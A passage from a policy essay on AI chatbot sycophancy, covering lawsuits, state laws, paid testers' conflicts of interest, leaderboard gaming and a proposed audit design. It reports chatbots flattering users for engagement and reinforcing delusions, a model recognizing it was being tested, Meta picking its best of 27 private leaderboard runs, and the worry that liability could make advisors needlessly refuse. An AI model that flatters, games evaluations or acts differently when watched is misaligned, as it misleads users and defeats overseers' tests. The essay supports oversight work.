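In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they warned that companies might already be liable under state laws that require risk warnings and forbid the sale of defective products.

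Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws on October 14, 2026. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and that the company also faces dozens of private suits.

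The states' claim about agreeableness resembles the claim that issuers' fees inflated ratings, and it needs the same kind of proof. The suits could force OpenAI to produce records of how it weighed retention when choosing among versions. Outsiders now know about this mainly from employees' accounts.

A suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, tested whether AI companies can use the free-speech defense that long protected rating agencies. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case over her son's suicide proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, so the case will not decide whether the defense applies. Kentucky's attorney general has reportedly filed the first state suit against a companion-chatbot company, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in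 Addressing AI Safety*. California has removed one possible defense in suits over harm from AI, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

Two states passed bills in 2026 that named sycophancy at some stage. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, and New York's governor signed a law on "unsafe" chatbot features on October 28. Both laws protect minors:

| | New York | California |
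|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either | the June version required measures against "excessively sycophantic" answers |
| Who can sue | the attorney general | public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents |
| Civil penalty | up to $25,000 per violation | in the June version, up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
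| Start | January 1, 2027 | most duties on July 1, 2027 |

The June version of the California bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. An answer was "excessively" sycophantic if it was likely to substantially impair the user's choices. This definition addresses the commercial incentive directly, and a company could measure the effect on engagement by comparing two versions of its AI. But the definition doesn't include a test of whether the user was right.

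New York's wording is much broader. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). An AI tutor that called a 15-year-old's essay excellent might violate the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) even if the essay was excellent. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

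Both laws may cover general chatbots. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, New York's covers most systems that hold an ongoing conversation, and California's probably covers those that remember users and can meet their social needs. Neither law bans flattering an adult whose age the company has checked, so the café owner gets little direct help. She might still benefit if companies train a single, less flattering model for everyone.

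Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State warned that the New York bill would effectively bar minors from useful tools. By contrast, OpenAI supported the California law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A group representing startups told California lawmakers that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies. If the group is right, the law could strengthen the largest AI companies, as official recognition once strengthened the three big rating agencies.

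### Published rates and default settings

Georgetown Law proposed that companies commit to publishing their sycophancy tests before each release, along with statistics on users' complaints. Buyers could then compare advisors before relying on one. Employers and software companies would probably use the figures more than individuals, since one employer's choice can affect thousands of staff.

The history of credit ratings suggests that disclosure has limits. Investors in mortgage securities only partly corrected for inflated ratings, even though they had money at stake, and investors apparently still suspected rating shopping after Europe introduced its disclosure rules. Users who want affirmation could even use a published rate of flattery to find the most flattering chatbot.

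A single rate can also mislead, because models flatter some users more than others. At the average rates in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a model would score 18 percent if 80 percent of a company's test users seemed open to disagreement, but 30 percent if only 20 percent did. Companies would therefore need a common test, and outsiders would have to run or check it.

Notices to affected users could be more useful than an average. The attorneys general asked companies to tell people directly if they had received harmful sycophantic answers, according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. The EU requires a rating agency to publish any error that affects its ratings. If the café owner had consulted ChatGPT during the April 2025 episode, a notice the following week might have led her to ask again before signing a lease. But companies would have less reason to look for faults if notices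 led to lawsuits.

Users could also choose how much encouragement they want. Some companies already let users choose from several personalities. LaMontagne describes a possible workplace version that gives more encouragement to an unsure new employee and less to an experienced manager. The setting should change only the tone, because if it also changed the facts, the people who most needed a warning could turn it off. The new employee and the manager should get the same sales forecast.

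Defaults matter because many users never change them. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off memory of past conversations by default for children, which should also remove some of the information that encourages sycophancy. A company that made candor the default for adults might lose users to a warmer rival. A rule that applied to all companies would reduce that risk, but regulators would have to define candor, and New York's lawmakers did not manage to define flattery.

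### The case for restraint

Users quickly rejected ChatGPT's flattering April 2025 update, which suggests they may limit flattery without help from regulators. Schneier, however, quotes Cheng and colleagues, who argue that there has been little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. Both views could be partly right if users like a little flattery but not a lot.

Users can react only to what they notice, so the market should restrain gushing praise better than it restrains a slanted choice of facts. Slanted selection seems to do more damage to people's judgment, yet New York's ban lists flattery first and does not mention slanted selection.

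Training fixes may also be easy to make. Some Claude models showed almost no inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, and leaving out a user's profile takes almost no effort. Legal action can be slow (S&P paid for its conduct about eight years later), so it could punish companies for a fault they had already fixed. But if a fix is easy, a rule requiring it would also be easy to obey. It is less clear whether a company would keep the fix if it reduced renewals, and only the companies have the data to estimate that loss.

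The strongest reason for caution about penalties for misplaced encouragement is that they could make advisors needlessly critical or unwilling to answer, much as liability may have made ratings defensive. A user whom a chatbot talks out of a good plan will probably never learn that the plan was good, so she is unlikely to sue. Refusals would also deprive users of useful advice, since the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment reduced people's errors even though it was sycophantic.

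Some encouragement may be worth keeping. The MIT researchers whom LaMontagne interviewed doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. One of them, Raphaël Raux, compares it to advice from a friend. People sometimes take advice better when the friend is kind, but softening the message can also backfire. Raux's team is testing when each happens.

These arguments apply mainly to the user's own interests. They barely apply to the founder's lender, who gains nothing from the encouragement she enjoyed, or to the café owner's staff, who will probably never know she asked a chatbot.

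## Outside testing of AI advisors, and who pays the testers

Most of the remedies above require measuring how much an advisor flatters its users. A court needs a measurement to judge whether a company was careless, and a city that buys advice for small businesses needs one to compare suppliers. AI companies run their own tests, but they also decide what counts as passing, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out. An outside tester has no subscribers to please, and it can put the same questions to every company's model and publish a bad result.

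But an outside tester needs clients. If an AI company picks the tester, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the arrangement is the same as the issuer-pays model in credit ratings, with the AI company as the issuer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many testers are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

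Suppose a tester charges $500,000 for a yearly test and expects to keep the client for six years. Even if the contract guarantees this year's fee whatever the result, a harsh report could lose the tester the $2.5 million it expects over the following five years.

### Bills and promises

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies. Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, has promoted this model for two years and sets it out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, and competing verifiers check whether they do. Companies opt in to earn public trust and clearer legal protection.

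AI companies would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under the main bills, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 will also hire their own auditors.

| | Who chooses and pays | What the tester checks | Is sycophancy covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (pending in Congress) | the AI company, from a licensed pool | protection against catastrophic risks | no |
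| California's SB 813 (failed in 2026) | the AI company | standards set by an accredited private body | only if that body included it |
| Connecticut's pilot | the AI company, from up to five approved verifiers | compliance with state AI and privacy laws | only where those laws cover it |
| White House accord (voluntary) | the AI company | the company's controls on its most advanced models | only if the company's own standards include it |

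The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules. It would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't hide a finished report the way an issuer can hide a shadow rating. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The department could order a new assessment to check an earlier one.

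The bill separately requires a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan. The company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules are sensible, but a company could still replace a strict auditor the following year.

Verifiers would also face little legal risk. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This protection is broader than the exemption from expert liability that rating agencies had until 2010.

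The bill doesn't cover sycophancy because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve specific conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. If a chatbot's encouragement led 20,000 café owners to lose $60,000 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion but would not count as a catastrophic risk. To cover sycophancy, Congress would have to add a category for small harms to many people and require a test for them.

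The FRONTIER Act is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, 2026). According to BillTrack50, the bill would override some state rules on AI audits but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. A state might therefore still be able to require sycophancy tests.

California's SB 813 would have shielded AI companies from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Connecticut's certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A legal benefit gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes a certificate worth buying even if it contains no information. Some economists explain the demand for credit ratings in the same way.

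Connecticut's consumer protection department runs the pilot, and a separate institute will evaluate it (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The same law sets rules for companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. A verifier could check whether a company obeys those rules, but it would check only what the law requires. Lawmakers would have to write a rule about how often chatbots wrongly agree with adults before verifiers would measure it.

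The White House accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Sycophancy could count as a failure of alignment, but the accord doesn't require companies to treat it as one.

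The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The simplest way to cover sycophancy would be to include it in the January standards, though the companies would still be writing the standards used to judge them.

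### Licenses, insurance or stricter independence

Defenders of private verifiers argue that governments can't keep up with the technology and that companies shouldn't grade themselves. They expect competition to improve the tests. Fathom also stresses that the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

How well that threat works depends on how often the government would discover bad work. In the earlier example, an agency with a fee of 1 told the truth only if its chance of exposure was above 25 percent. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might keep its license for years. Sycophancy is much easier to check because another tester can ask the same model the same questions a week later.

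The threat of revoking a verifier's license also works only if other verifiers can take its place. The large rating agencies survived the financial crisis partly because investors and issuers had few alternatives. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that AI evaluation is still a young field.

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom author compares verification to an independent crash test of the product. The comparison fits a sycophancy test better than the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, verifiers would mostly assess a company's safety plans, management and monitoring. Fathom's model is broader than the bill. At a conference session summarized in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, Fathom's representative listed child safety and data privacy among the outcomes verifiers would assess.

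The Institute for Law & AI objects that verifiers chosen and paid by AI companies have a financial reason to be lenient. It would instead require AI companies to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, whereas a verifier has already collected its fee. In another article, the institute adds that insurers gain from making their customers safer, as car insurers do when they offer safety training or monitor driving.

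An insurer that covers an AI company has a direct interest in assessing its advisor accurately, but only for losses that a court would make the company pay. Suppose flattery costs the company's users $50 million a year and they recover 2 percent of it in damages. Eliminating the flattery saves the insurer at most $1 million a year, so it won't spend more than that on it. The insurer also loses nothing when a chatbot discourages a good plan, so it might push the company toward defensive advice.

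Insurers may not want the business either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. For sycophancy, insurance therefore looks like a supplement to testing, and one that works only after courts begin to award damages.

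Some legal scholars have proposed strict liability for financial gatekeepers such as auditors and rating agencies, which would then owe damages even if they had been careful. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues that this approach is inadequate for those who check AI. She contrasts finance, which is bound by rules, with AI, which is still in flux.

Researchers still measure sycophancy in different ways, so a careful tester could approve a model that fails a better test the next year. A tester that owed damages for every such case might refuse to approve anything, much as rating agencies in 2010 refused to let issuers cite their ratings.

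Langenbucher prefers rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Testers would have to be accredited and meet independence requirements like those for the EU's notified bodies, which check products before sale. They would disclose their methods and give each system a short certificate or score. None of this requires the near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act, since a court could still ask whether the tester had done competent work.

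Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, come closest to covering sycophancy. Their proposed audits would check for errors that harm users and for social effects such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a nonprofit that audits the auditors under government-approved standards. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

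Many of the contributors work for organizations that test AI models, so they may gain if audits become common. But their proposals on payment and shopping for auditors would restrict their own industry.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Public leaderboards seem to avoid the problem of paying testers because users do the testing for free. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes.

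Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the votes partly reward agreement, even with users who are wrong about morals or relationships. A company that climbs this ranking may have made its model better at giving advice, more flattering, or both.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score is on average about two standard deviations too high. Picking the best of many private scores is rating shopping, and Meta had far more scores to choose from than any issuer had ratings.

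Chatbot Arena began as a university project. The company that grew out of it raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI companies later that year, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. The rankings come from public votes, which makes it hard for a company to buy a rank. But the site's owner decides how many versions a company may test in private and which results to show.

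### How a sycophancy audit could work

A better audit would keep users' preference for agreement from influencing the results and would not let the company choose its tester. The design proposed below combines methods from earlier experiments and reforms.

The auditors start by writing 400 disputes, each told from both sides. In one version, the café owner says she wants to open a second café. In the other, her sister, who owns half the business, says she wants to stop the expansion. Both versions include the same accounts and the same $60,000 of savings. If an advisor supports each sister when she asks, its answer depends on who is asking rather than on the plan.

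The auditors count how often the advisor sides with both narrators and subtract how often it sides against both:

| Invented advisor | Sides with both narrators | Sides against both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 35% | 5% | +30 |
| Harsh | 5% | 35% | −30 |
| Guessing at random | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Mostly consistent | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The subtraction penalizes harshness as well as flattery, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot discourage everyone. But an advisor that guesses and one that refuses to take sides both score zero, so the auditors have to report the separate percentages too.

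Consistent advice can still be wrong. An advisor that favored expansion in every dispute would also score zero. The audit therefore needs some cases with known answers, such as accounts that the user is sure are right but that contain an arithmetic error. The auditors should also record which facts each answer mentions, since a slanted choice of facts can mislead people even when the answer contains no praise. They should run some cases with stored notes about the user, because such notes made the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment more sycophantic.

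The auditors keep the cases secret and replace them after use. Otherwise the company could train its model on them and improve its score without changing its advice on anything else. The cases are hard to keep secret because testers normally send readable questions to the company's own computers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a pilot by the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, but the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

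A model may also recognize a test it has never seen. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, including during a test of whether it would simply validate a user's political views. A model that detects a test might answer more frankly than it would with customers.

No known method can guarantee that a model won't recognize a test, but auditors can make recognition less likely by using messy disputes from real volunteers and submitting some of them through ordinary customer accounts, much as Mullainathan and colleagues sent trained people to pose as financial advisers' clients. Ordinary accounts also make it harder for a company to give testers a special version. The auditors could then compare the results with a sample of real conversations, stripped of personal details. If the model agreed with users much more often in the real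 conversations, that would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the test, because real users ask different questions.

If a public board assigns each audit at random to an accredited tester, as Gujarat's reform did with pollution auditors, companies can't choose the tester who gives them the best score. Without random assignment, a company could hire three testers and publish only the most favorable result. If testers' scores for the same model had a standard deviation of three points, this would make the model look about 2.5 points better than it is, on average. Random assignment can't help much if there are only two or three competent testers. Testers might also favor a company that could later hire them as consultants, so the board would have to ban such work for some years after an audit.

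AI companies pay a levy into a common fund, which pays the testers a fixed fee. Suppose twelve companies each need four audits a year at $400,000 per audit. The fund must raise $19.2 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of the companies' income if they earn $60 billion between them. Testers no longer have to fear losing a client, but the companies can still lobby the fund's board for easier cases or lower fees. If the fee doesn't cover the work, testers will do it less thoroughly.

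Within two weeks, a second tester repeats a random fifth of the disputes. The company has to keep the audited version available, because otherwise an update could explain any difference between the two testers' results. Rechecking 80 disputes would almost certainly expose a tester that reported the flattering advisor's 35 percent as 15 percent, but not one that reported it as 32 percent. Over 25 audits by the same tester, the 2,000 rechecked disputes would usually reveal that three-point gap. Rechecks can't detect an error that both testers share, such as a grading rule that counts politeness as agreement.

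Finally, the board publishes every result, so that a company can't hide a bad one. Each score needs a margin of error, which for the flattering advisor would be between five and six points, so buyers shouldn't read much into a three-point difference between rivals. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so each score also needs an expiry date. If a company changes its model, the board marks the old score as out of date until a new audit is ready.

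Publishing an audit's results doesn't take a flattering advisor off the market, and some users may prefer one. An audit could keep such a model from the public only if it took place before release and someone other than the company's growth managers had the power to delay the launch.
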